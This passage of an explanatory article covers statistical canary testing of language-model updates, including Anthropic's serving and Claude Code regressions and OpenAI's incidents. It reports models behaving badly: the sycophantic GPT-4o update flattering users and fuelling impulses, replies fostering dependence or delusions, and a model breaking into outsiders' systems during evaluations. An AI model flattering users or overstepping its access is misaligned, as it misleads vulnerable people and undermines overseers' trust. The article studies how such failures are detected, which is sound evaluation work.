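Repeating prompts means the team needs far fewer of them, but it doesn't reduce the number of answers. Ten answers to each of 810 prompts is 8,100 answers per version, slightly more than the 7,800 needed with one answer each. In the last column, the total rises from 8,600 to almost 16,000, and even unlimited repetition would still leave the team needing about 780 prompts. A team with plenty of suitable prompts is therefore better off using new ones. Repetition helps when prompts are scarce, as they are in a hand-written test set.

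Many standard test sets are small. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, Wang calculates that a difference must reach 11 percentage points to be statistically significant if the models' results are compared as separate groups. Comparing the results problem by problem lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also collecting enough repeated answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

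Wang also used 500 software-repair tasks to compare two training runs that began from the same model. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. When Wang averaged the results of five successive training checkpoints, the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors.

The first few repetitions help most. In Miller's example of a single model answering questions that range evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. The most that extra answers can cut is two thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions. For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without reasoning first, a team can get the full two-thirds reduction by using the model's probability for the correct option instead of sampling answers. That doesn't work for a long reply,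 where no single token is the answer.

Repeating a test can also mislead a team about how much noise is left. Some researchers run the same test set several times and report the spread of the scores as their margin of error. Wang points out that this spread leaves out the luck of which questions are in the set. A model could get the same score on every run and still do much worse on another equally good set of questions.

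An ordinary canary can't use repeated answers this way, because each user sends a prompt to one version and gets one reply. To get repeated answers, the company has to run the prompts again outside the live service.

### Faults that pass for bad luck

Randomness makes individual complaints hard to check. Suppose a prompt normally gets a bad answer 5% of the time and a fault raises that to 20%. An engineer who receives a complaint and resends the prompt will probably get a good answer whether or not the fault exists. Telling the two rates apart takes about 78 answers each from the healthy and faulty versions. If a fault affects only 0.8% of requests, the engineer has to resend the prompt about 370 times for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once.

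*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the company ran into this problem in August and September 2025, when three faults in the software that serves Claude overlapped. In early August some users reported that Claude's answers had got worse, but Anthropic had trouble distinguishing these reports from the normal variation in user feedback. It began investigating in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

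The first fault began on August 5, when the routing software started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers caused more requests to be misrouted. The misrouted share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

Misrouting affected many more people than those percentages suggest. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. On Amazon's cloud service, the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded 0.18%.

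The second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured its Google-made chips. The models occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might get a Thai or Chinese word in the middle of the answer. Some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week.

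The third fault's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its software for Google's chips sometimes lost the most probable token at temperature 0, and added a workaround. The token was lost because the model calculated its probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler switched some steps to 32-bit numbers for speed, so the steps could differ on which token was most probable.

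In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround. Its engineers didn't know that the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes and model settings, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. Failures could also depend on which operations ran before or after it, or on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

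Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. They later replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Users had little chance of working this out. The Decoder reported that by late August developers were sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, and that some suspected Anthropic of deliberately throttling the service. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load.

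### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Its engineers also try the model themselves, and changes go first to a small canary group. Anthropic admits that its evaluations did not pick up the decline users were reporting. One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a bad token breaks a line of code and the model then repairs it, a test that checks only the finished program still passes, even though the user had to wait through the mistake and the repair.

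Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting when engineers could read conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Engineers often couldn't examine the exchanges they needed to reproduce a bug. Each fault also caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports looked like random, inconsistent deterioration. Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately linked them to that day's traffic change.

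Anthropic doesn't report what the canary groups measured, but they probably had little chance of catching the routing fault at the start. Suppose misrouted requests failed 20% of the time instead of 5%, which is a guess because Anthropic hasn't published the real figure. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate rises from 5.00% to 5.12%, and a small canary needs about 270,000 judged conversations to detect the change. With 16% misrouted, the rate rises to 7.4%, and about 810 conversations are enough. By then the fault had been live for more than three weeks, so a canary window that opened when it began would almost certainly have closed.

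Because the model's answers varied randomly, everyone could attribute each bad answer to chance. The randomness also made bad answers hard to reproduce, which delayed the diagnosis once Anthropic was looking. It didn't create the sample-size problem, since testing a deterministic model with the same failure rates would take just as many conversations.

Users' detailed reports eventually helped Anthropic identify and isolate the bugs, and the company thanked them in its status notice, *Model output quality* (2025). It has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of its software, and promised to run quality checks continuously on the live service, where they could catch a routing fault. When users complained about Claude Code again in 2026, Anthropic could immediately rule out the serving layer.

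InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who criticized the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one small piece of software at a time. Hearn has a point, because routing and token selection are ordinary software even if the model's answers are random. Engineers can give such code fixed inputs and fixed random numbers and check that it returns exactly the right result, without statistics. Such a test could well have caught the routing error. The token-selection bug would have been harder to catch, because a test would have had to use one of the batch sizes that triggered it.

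## Failures that are rare or confined to a few users

A canary catches a fault only if its own traffic triggers the fault. Some failures are rare for everyone, such as one reply in a million going badly wrong. Some are common, but only in a small slice of the traffic, such as sessions resumed after an hour's break. Others have triggers that don't exist until everyone has the model, such as a trick for getting around its safety training that spreads on a forum. More traffic helps with rare failures, and counting each slice separately helps with concentrated ones, but neither helps with triggers that don't exist yet.

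### What a clean record proves

Suppose a canary handles n conversations and none of them fails in a particular way. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. That chance drops to 5% when np is about 3, so at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The rule is standard in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety staff, explains that regulators require it for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. For a canary of 500,000 conversations with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 6 per million. A service with 100 million conversations a day could therefore still have up to 600 failures a day.

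| True failure rate | Chance that 500,000 conversations contain at least one | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of at least one | Failures per day at 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | almost 100% | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 300,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 39% | 3 million | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 5% | 30 million | 10 |

The rule also applies to subgroups, but only the conversations from that subgroup count. If 1,000 of the 500,000 conversations were in Welsh and had no recorded failures, this shows only that the failure rate in Welsh is probably below 0.3%.

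A single failure in the canary is weak evidence of a regression if the old version also fails once in a million conversations, since a canary of this size would contain at least one such failure 39% of the time. It is much stronger evidence if the old version has handled 100 million conversations without such a failure. The old rate is then probably below 3 in 100 million, which would give the canary at most a 1.5% chance of containing one by coincidence. To detect a doubling from one to two failures per million, a small canary needs about 12 million judged conversations.

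A failure that occurs only once is also easy to overlook. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, searched about 700,000 live conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that the search would reliably find any kind that occurred at least ten times. It found none, so they calculated that a new kind was unlikely to occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations. This limit is nearly seven times higher than the rule of three would give, because they assumed that reliable detection takes ten occurrences rather than one. At 100 million conversations a day, a kind of misbehaviour just below the limit would occur nearly 2,900 times a day.

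There may also be many kinds of rare failure. If a thousand kinds each occurred once in a million conversations, together they would affect one conversation in a thousand. A canary of 500,000 conversations would include about 390 of those kinds and miss the other 610. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a way to set an upper limit on the combined probability of the kinds that testers haven't yet seen. In a trial on real sessions with programming agents, that probability fell slowly from about 15% to below 10% as the sample grew. The trial was meant to check the mathematics and didn't closely imitate how companies test their models.

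### Finding one bad conversation among 500,000

Even if the canary contains a bad conversation, the company still has to find it. Nobody can read 500,000 conversations before the window closes, so the company uses a detector, typically another model, to flag suspicious ones. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, it will raise about 500 false alarms in the canary. At one failure per million conversations, the expected number of real failures there is 0.5. The control produces false alarms at the same rate, so comparing the two flag rates would not reveal the failure.

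Reviewers could still read all 500 flagged conversations and find the real case, if there is one. But on the full service, the detector would flag 100,000 harmless conversations a day and at most 100 real failures. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI tolerates some false alarms because a stricter detector would miss too many real cases.

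A serious failure can also go unnoticed in a company's records for months. In 2026 Anthropic searched records of its own tests for cases where a model had broken into outsiders' computer systems. It did not find one incident from January until August, because an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had left out the set that contained it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. All the incidents happened in evaluations, so they can't be used to estimate how often customers encounter such behaviour. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could search on that scale.

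### When a few cases carry most of the harm

A failure rate counts every failure equally, but a chatbot that encourages a suicide does far more harm than one that gets a recipe wrong. A team might therefore prefer to measure average harm per conversation, but rare, severe cases make that average very hard to estimate.

Suppose 5% of conversations contain a minor failure, with a harm of 1 unit, and one in a million contains a severe failure, with a harm of 100,000 units. Minor failures add 0.05 units to the average harm per conversation and severe ones add 0.10, so the true average is 0.15. A canary of 500,000 conversations has a 61% chance of containing no severe failures, and its measured average would then be about 0.05, a third of the true average. With one severe failure the measured average would be about 0.25, and with two about 0.45, so a canary of this size can't produce a figure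 close to 0.15.

Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true average takes about 44 million conversations. Smaller canaries will usually underestimate the harm and occasionally overestimate it badly. The usual confidence interval doesn't help, because it is calculated from the variation in the sample, and a sample with no severe cases varies very little. A team that cares about severe harm does better to count severe cases separately and investigate each one.

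### Rare harms that a company already measures

A rare harm can still be easy to measure on a large service. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that, of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, cited the 0.07% alongside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had reported. Together, those two figures imply about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

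If an update raised the rate from 0.07% to 0.10%, a test would need about 150,000 users in each of two equal groups to detect the increase with 80% power. Each group would be 0.02% of ChatGPT's users. An imperfect detector would require a larger test, but one that is still feasible. If the detector caught 80% of real cases and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users, the measured rates would be 0.156% and 0.180%, and the test would need about 470,000 users per group.

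This works only if the detector makes the same mistakes on both versions. Suppose the new version writes in a more emotional style, and the detector wrongly flags 0.124% of healthy users instead of 0.100%. The measured rate would rise by as much as before, even though no one's mental health had changed.

The 0.07% figure is a share of users, many of whom would have been in distress whatever ChatGPT wrote. Williams and colleagues measured how often the model's own replies were at fault. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, replies that encouraged harmful emotional dependence rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000, and replies that reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs rose from 3.5 to 5.2. By the formula, a small canary needs about 47,000 judged replies to detect the first increase and 1.2 million to detect the second.

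The measured rate of 3.5 per 100,000 includes any false alarms, so OpenAI's graders wrongly flag at most about 0.0035% of replies. With a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1%, the 1.2 million would become 45 million. The graders may still miss many real cases.

Williams and colleagues compared different months, so part of either rise may come from changes in what people asked. They found that rates of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models. A canary with a simultaneous control avoids the problem of comparing different months. It can also correct a wrong forecast. Before looking at the live results for GPT-5.4, the researchers had used replayed conversations to make a final prediction, which wrongly pointed to a small fall in emotional reliance.

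OpenAI has also measured improvement in live traffic. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 in autumn 2025 cut the rate of replies that fell short of its mental health standards by 65%. It warns that its prevalence estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop, and clinicians who rated the same replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, the size of the canary doesn't prevent OpenAI from measuring a harm that it has already defined and learned to detect. A detector for psychosis, however, won't flag a kind of failure that nobody has anticipated.

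### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

A model may refuse a harmful prompt many times and still give a harmful answer on the thousandth try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such small probabilities to forecast failures that don't appear in a small test. For each test prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt produces a given behaviour. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to that of the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

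The extrapolation relies on a regular pattern. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces the behaviour once in 10⁶ tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 will produce the behaviour about once in 460 tries (an exponent of about 2.7), and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60 (an exponent of about 1.8).

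Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, predicts such a line for many kinds of data.

They tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with machine-written requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts.

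Much of the risk comes from a few prompts, but it can also add up across many low-risk ones. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%, even though no single prompt looks dangerous.

Jones and colleagues assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts after release as in the test, and that nobody will adapt their attempts to the model's replies. In their experiments, the full set was at most a thousand times larger than the test set. The line is based on only ten prompts, so an unusual test set can skew it. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer, because estimating the latter takes many samples per prompt.

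Later work reduces the number of samples needed for that estimate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, can estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also show that checking only one reply per request can miss many failures. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they checked only its most probable reply to each. When they drew 10,000 samples per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

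Rewording a request can also make a failure far more likely. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording. A canary that contains only the safer wording provides almost no information about how the model responds to the riskier one.

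Rarer failures are even harder to measure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion on small models. Some methods returned zero for the rarest events, and another tended to overestimate. They conclude that the best method depends on whether a missed risk or a false alarm is worse. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe the field as still at an early stage, and their experiments use a tiny model that writes children's stories. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead describes a way to train agents so that their rare failures are easier to forecast.

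A company could use these forecasts to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, since even a tenfold error is tolerable when the forecast is far from the company's risk limit. They are less suited to spotting regressions, because if an update tripled a risk, a tenfold error could hide the increase. The forecasts also need repeated replies, which a canary can't provide, and someone has to name the behaviour before anyone can forecast it.

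### Common failures in a small slice

A failure can be frequent where it occurs and still barely affect the average. Suppose a fault raises the failure rate from 5% to 25% in 1% of conversations and has no effect on the rest. The overall rate rises from 5.0% to 5.2%, and a small canary needs about 97,000 judged conversations to detect the increase. If the team measures the affected slice separately, it needs only about 26 conversations from that slice, and a canary of 2,600 conversations would contain about that many.

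The team won't know beforehand which slice to watch, but watching many takes surprisingly few extra conversations. If it checks 1,000 slices and tightens the limit on each to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, it needs about 80 conversations from the affected slice. A canary of 8,000 conversations would supply them, still far fewer than 97,000. The harder part is including the right slice. Dashboards might well separate sessions by country, language and device, but few would separate them by how long the user had been away.

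OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its replies for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few replies asked colleagues to include it in the check. Its use had risen by 175%, which didn't look especially alarming at the time.

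OpenAI found the connection months later, after staff and users noticed an even bigger increase with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions. A Nerdy reply was about 78 times as likely to mention goblins as any other reply. While training that personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given high scores to metaphors about creatures like goblins.

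The habit of mentioning goblins had also spread to replies without the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. It had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Counting a word takes no judge and produces almost no false alarms, so this was about the easiest kind of regression to measure. It still took months to explain, because nobody had a reason to split the count by personality.

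### Three changes to Claude Code

The three changes that Anthropic blamed for the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 did more damage, and each affected a different part of the traffic.

| Change | In effect | Traffic affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 users on the default setting | Faster but less intelligent work |
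| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 sessions resumed after more than an hour | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

Anthropic's own tests had shown that lower reasoning effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much less waiting on most tasks, and it told users inside the program about the change. After complaints, it made the setting easier to see and change, but most users stayed on the new default. A canary would have added little, because Anthropic had already measured the loss and misjudged how much users would mind it.

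The idle-session fault was a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model can refer to its reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic also stores copies of recently processed conversations, which makes the next request faster and cheaper, but deletes the stored copies after a period of inactivity. Engineers decided to drop a session's old reasoning once after an hour's break, to reduce the cost of resuming it.

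A bug made the program drop Claude's earlier reasoning on every later turn as well, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was partway through a task, the program dropped even the reasoning for that task. Claude continued with less and less record of why it had started, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Because of the constant deletions, the stored copies also no longer matched, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

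The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Once they started looking, they took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. A canary shorter than an hour couldn't have caught the bug, because no session could have started on the new version and sat idle long enough to trigger it.

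Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. Code review can find a bug like this without waiting for a user to take the break that triggers it.

Anthropic found the 3% drop caused by the instruction to write less only when engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran broader evaluations. One of those evaluations showed the drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A live test could also detect a drop this size. If 3% means three percentage points, and a fifth of coding tasks already fail, a small canary would need about 1,500 tasks, but someone would have to judge whether the code in each one is right.

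The changes reached different users at different times, so Anthropic saw what looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. It had started investigating in early March but at first couldn't tell the complaints from ordinary variation, as with the serving faults of the previous summer. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an independent audit of 6,852 session files by a user, Stella Laurenzo, who found that Claude had become more likely to start editing before it had researched the problem. Anthropic didn't confirm every detail of the audit, but the symptoms fit the three changes. The company says that users who sent in reports or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible, and it has since promised longer and more gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce quality.

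### Triggers that arrive after the release

Some failures can't occur in a canary because the circumstances that cause them come later. Deliberate misuse is the clearest example. Suppose people make 50,000 attempts a day to get around a model's safety training, and each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a wording that works reliably. A 5% canary that runs for a day receives about 2,500 attempts, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.25%. After 20 days of full release, the chance of at least one success is 63%.

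If the person who finds the wording posts it online, thousands of others can use it the same day, and the original rate of one in a million no longer predicts how often the failure occurs. The canary probably also receives fewer attempts to break the model than its share of traffic suggests, because people who enjoy breaking new models have little reason to start until a company announces one.

New uses also change the traffic. Developers connect a model to software that its maker has never seen, and people give a more capable model work that nobody gave the old one. Williams and colleagues list new applications, outside tools, world events and seasonal habits among the reasons why past conversations may not represent future ones. They caution that their forecasts, which held up reasonably well across several GPT-5 models, may not do so after a sudden change in what a model can do. A canary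 has an advantage over such forecasts because its users can try new things with the new version, but a company that opens the model to outside developers only at full release won't see what they build until then.

Full release also makes it easier for users to recognise a fault. If a user in a 1% canary notices that the assistant has become forgetful and asks a colleague about it, there is a 99% chance that the colleague still has the old version and will say that it works fine. After full release, the colleague has the fault too, and so does everyone who reads their complaint.

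## Metrics that improve when the model gets worse

A fault can affect every user and still pass a canary if the metrics don't get worse when the model does. Some metrics don't measure the harm, such as latency when the model gives wrong medical advice. Others improve while the model gets worse, as waiting times did when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort.

A team can't detect harm by collecting more data on a metric that the harm doesn't affect. If the metric rises with the harm, more data makes the team more confident that the update is good.

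### What extra data does to a misleading metric

Suppose an update makes a chatbot flatter its users, and this raises the thumbs-up share of ratings from 70% to 71%. The team only wants to know whether the update is worse, so it uses a one-sided test, which flags the update if the share falls by more than 1.645 standard errors. This test flags 5% of harmless updates by chance.

With 4,200 ratings in each group, the one-point rise equals one standard error. The test flags the update only if the observed difference falls at least 2.645 standard errors below its true value, which happens by chance only 0.4% of the time. The test is therefore about twelve times less likely to flag this harmful update than a harmless one.

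The table shows the results as ratings accumulate. The last column reports the same test run in the opposite direction, to check whether the update looks significantly better.

| Ratings per group | Chance that a blind metric flags the update | Chance that the thumbs-up share flags it | Chance that the thumbs-up share shows a significant improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,200 | 5% | 0.4% | 26% |
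| 17,000 | 5% | 0.01% | 64% |
| 38,000 | 5% | under 0.001% | 91% |
| 67,000 | 5% | under 0.001% | 99% |

The last column also gives the chance that the canary blocks a later update that removes the flattery. Such an update would lower the thumbs-up share from 71% back to 70%. With 67,000 ratings per group, the test would flag that drop as a regression 99% of the time.

An average can improve while some users are badly harmed, even when it measures the right thing. Suppose a company could measure exactly how much an update helps or harms each user, and 99% of users gain 1 point while 1% lose 30. The average change is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 30 = +0.69, so the update looks like an improvement. On a service with 100 million users, a million people would be 30 points worse off. With these gains and losses, the average turns negative only when more than 1 in 31 users, or about 3.2%, are harmed.

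The harmed minority can even cause the increase in engagement metrics, which measure how much or how often people use a product. Suppose everyone has three conversations a day, and an update draws 1% of users into obsessive use at 30 a day. The average rises from 3 to 3.27, a gain of 9%, although nothing has changed for the other 99%. The share of users who return each day is distorted less, because each person counts only once. If half of all users return on a given day and the obsessive 1% now return every day, the harm still raises the share, but only from 50% to 50.5%.

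### A search engine that earned more by failing

Search engines had this problem long before chatbots did. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes an experiment on Bing in which a bug gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. Users had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts looked relevant next to such bad results.

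Microsoft's executives wanted Bing to gain a larger share of all searches and to earn more from each one. Judged by queries and revenue, the bug was a triumph. To find out what had gone wrong with the metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't show which version is better, because the company decides how many people get each one. Queries per session is ambiguous, because an increase may mean that people are struggling to find an answer and a decrease may mean that they have given up. That leaves sessions per user, which became a key part of how Bing judges experiments, on the reasoning that satisfied users come back more often.

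For example, suppose a typical user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each. The bug raises queries per session to 2.2, which increases the monthly total from 20 to 22. If the user later becomes frustrated and drops to 8 sessions, the total falls to 17.6. A short experiment ends before this drop, so it records only the increase. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

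A metric can also rise because an update changes what the company records. In another Microsoft experiment, extra code slowed the page slightly after each click, yet users seemed to click more. The delay gave browsers more time to report each click before loading the next page, so fewer clicks went missing from the data.

Only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. A 30% gain from a single change is therefore more likely to come from a fault than a modest gain is, and a team should investigate it before trusting it.

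### How a flattering GPT-4o won its test

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them more than the facts justify. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The fault began in training, where OpenAI scores the model's responses and makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores come from several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward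 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers built many versions of the update and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on some of its users, and the clear winner was a version that staff called HH. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success at the company.

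User approval had therefore shaped the model twice, first as a reward in training and then as a way to choose between candidates. The choice alone can increase flattery. Suppose users' preferences depend equally on how useful and how flattering a candidate is, and the two qualities vary independently and by the same amount. If a company tests five candidates and picks the users' favourite, the winner will on average be about 0.8 standard deviations above a typical candidate in both usefulness and flattery. With 20 candidates, both figures rise to about 1.3. If training on user ratings has already made every candidate more flattering, the A/B test can't correct this, because it also selects for user approval.

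HH also had to pass a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said that the team set up a channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. In both accounts, people inside the company had noticed something wrong before the launch.

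OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although the company's own guidelines listed it as a behavior to avoid and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI had to weigh good scores and happy users against a few people's unfavorable impressions. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout to ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, the model replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

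People in the A/B test may have liked a model that the public ridiculed because a compliment is pleasant the first time and becomes irritating only with repetition. This explanation fits *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident, which attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Alternatively, most people may have still liked HH after the full release while a vocal minority hated it. Users could also compare screenshots once everyone had the same model. OpenAI's two accounts don't give the size of the test or of HH's lead, so it is hard to tell how much each explanation contributed.

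Willison (2025), a blogger who follows these models closely, thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over testers' vibe checks. The outcome supports this view, but a single case can't show how reliable vibe checks are. Testers may also have disliked earlier updates that turned out well, and a company that stopped a launch whenever someone felt uneasy would release very little. Still, the testers had an advantage here regardless of sample size, because they were judging whether the model behaved well, while the A/B test measured whether people liked it.

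### The version that came back

The rollback restored a version called GG, which OpenAI had released in late March. After the incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and programming.

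A canary compares a new version with the old one, which may not be good enough itself. Suppose a company would accept excessive flattery in 2% of replies, and the current version produces it in 10%. Even if the company measures flattery perfectly, an update that also produces it in 10% passes the canary, and one that produces it in 8% counts as an improvement. An update that produces it in 20% fails, and the rollback returns users to the version that produces it in 10%.

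There had been signs of trouble before HH. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. The senders were praising the model, so they would presumably give it a thumbs-up and come back the next day.

A company could set a standard that doesn't depend on the previous version by comparing the model with people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on requests for personal advice and other prompts, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models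 sided with them 51% of the time on average. Reddit's voters have their own biases, but the results were similar with other human judges.

A company can miss sycophancy in its model if it only compares the model with competitors. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 54 models from eight companies the same opening messages about 30 decisions. Every model offered more arguments for the option the user was leaning towards than against it.

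### What people approve of in experiments

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how sycophantic answers affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half got a sycophantic version, and the other half got one that disapproved of what they had done.

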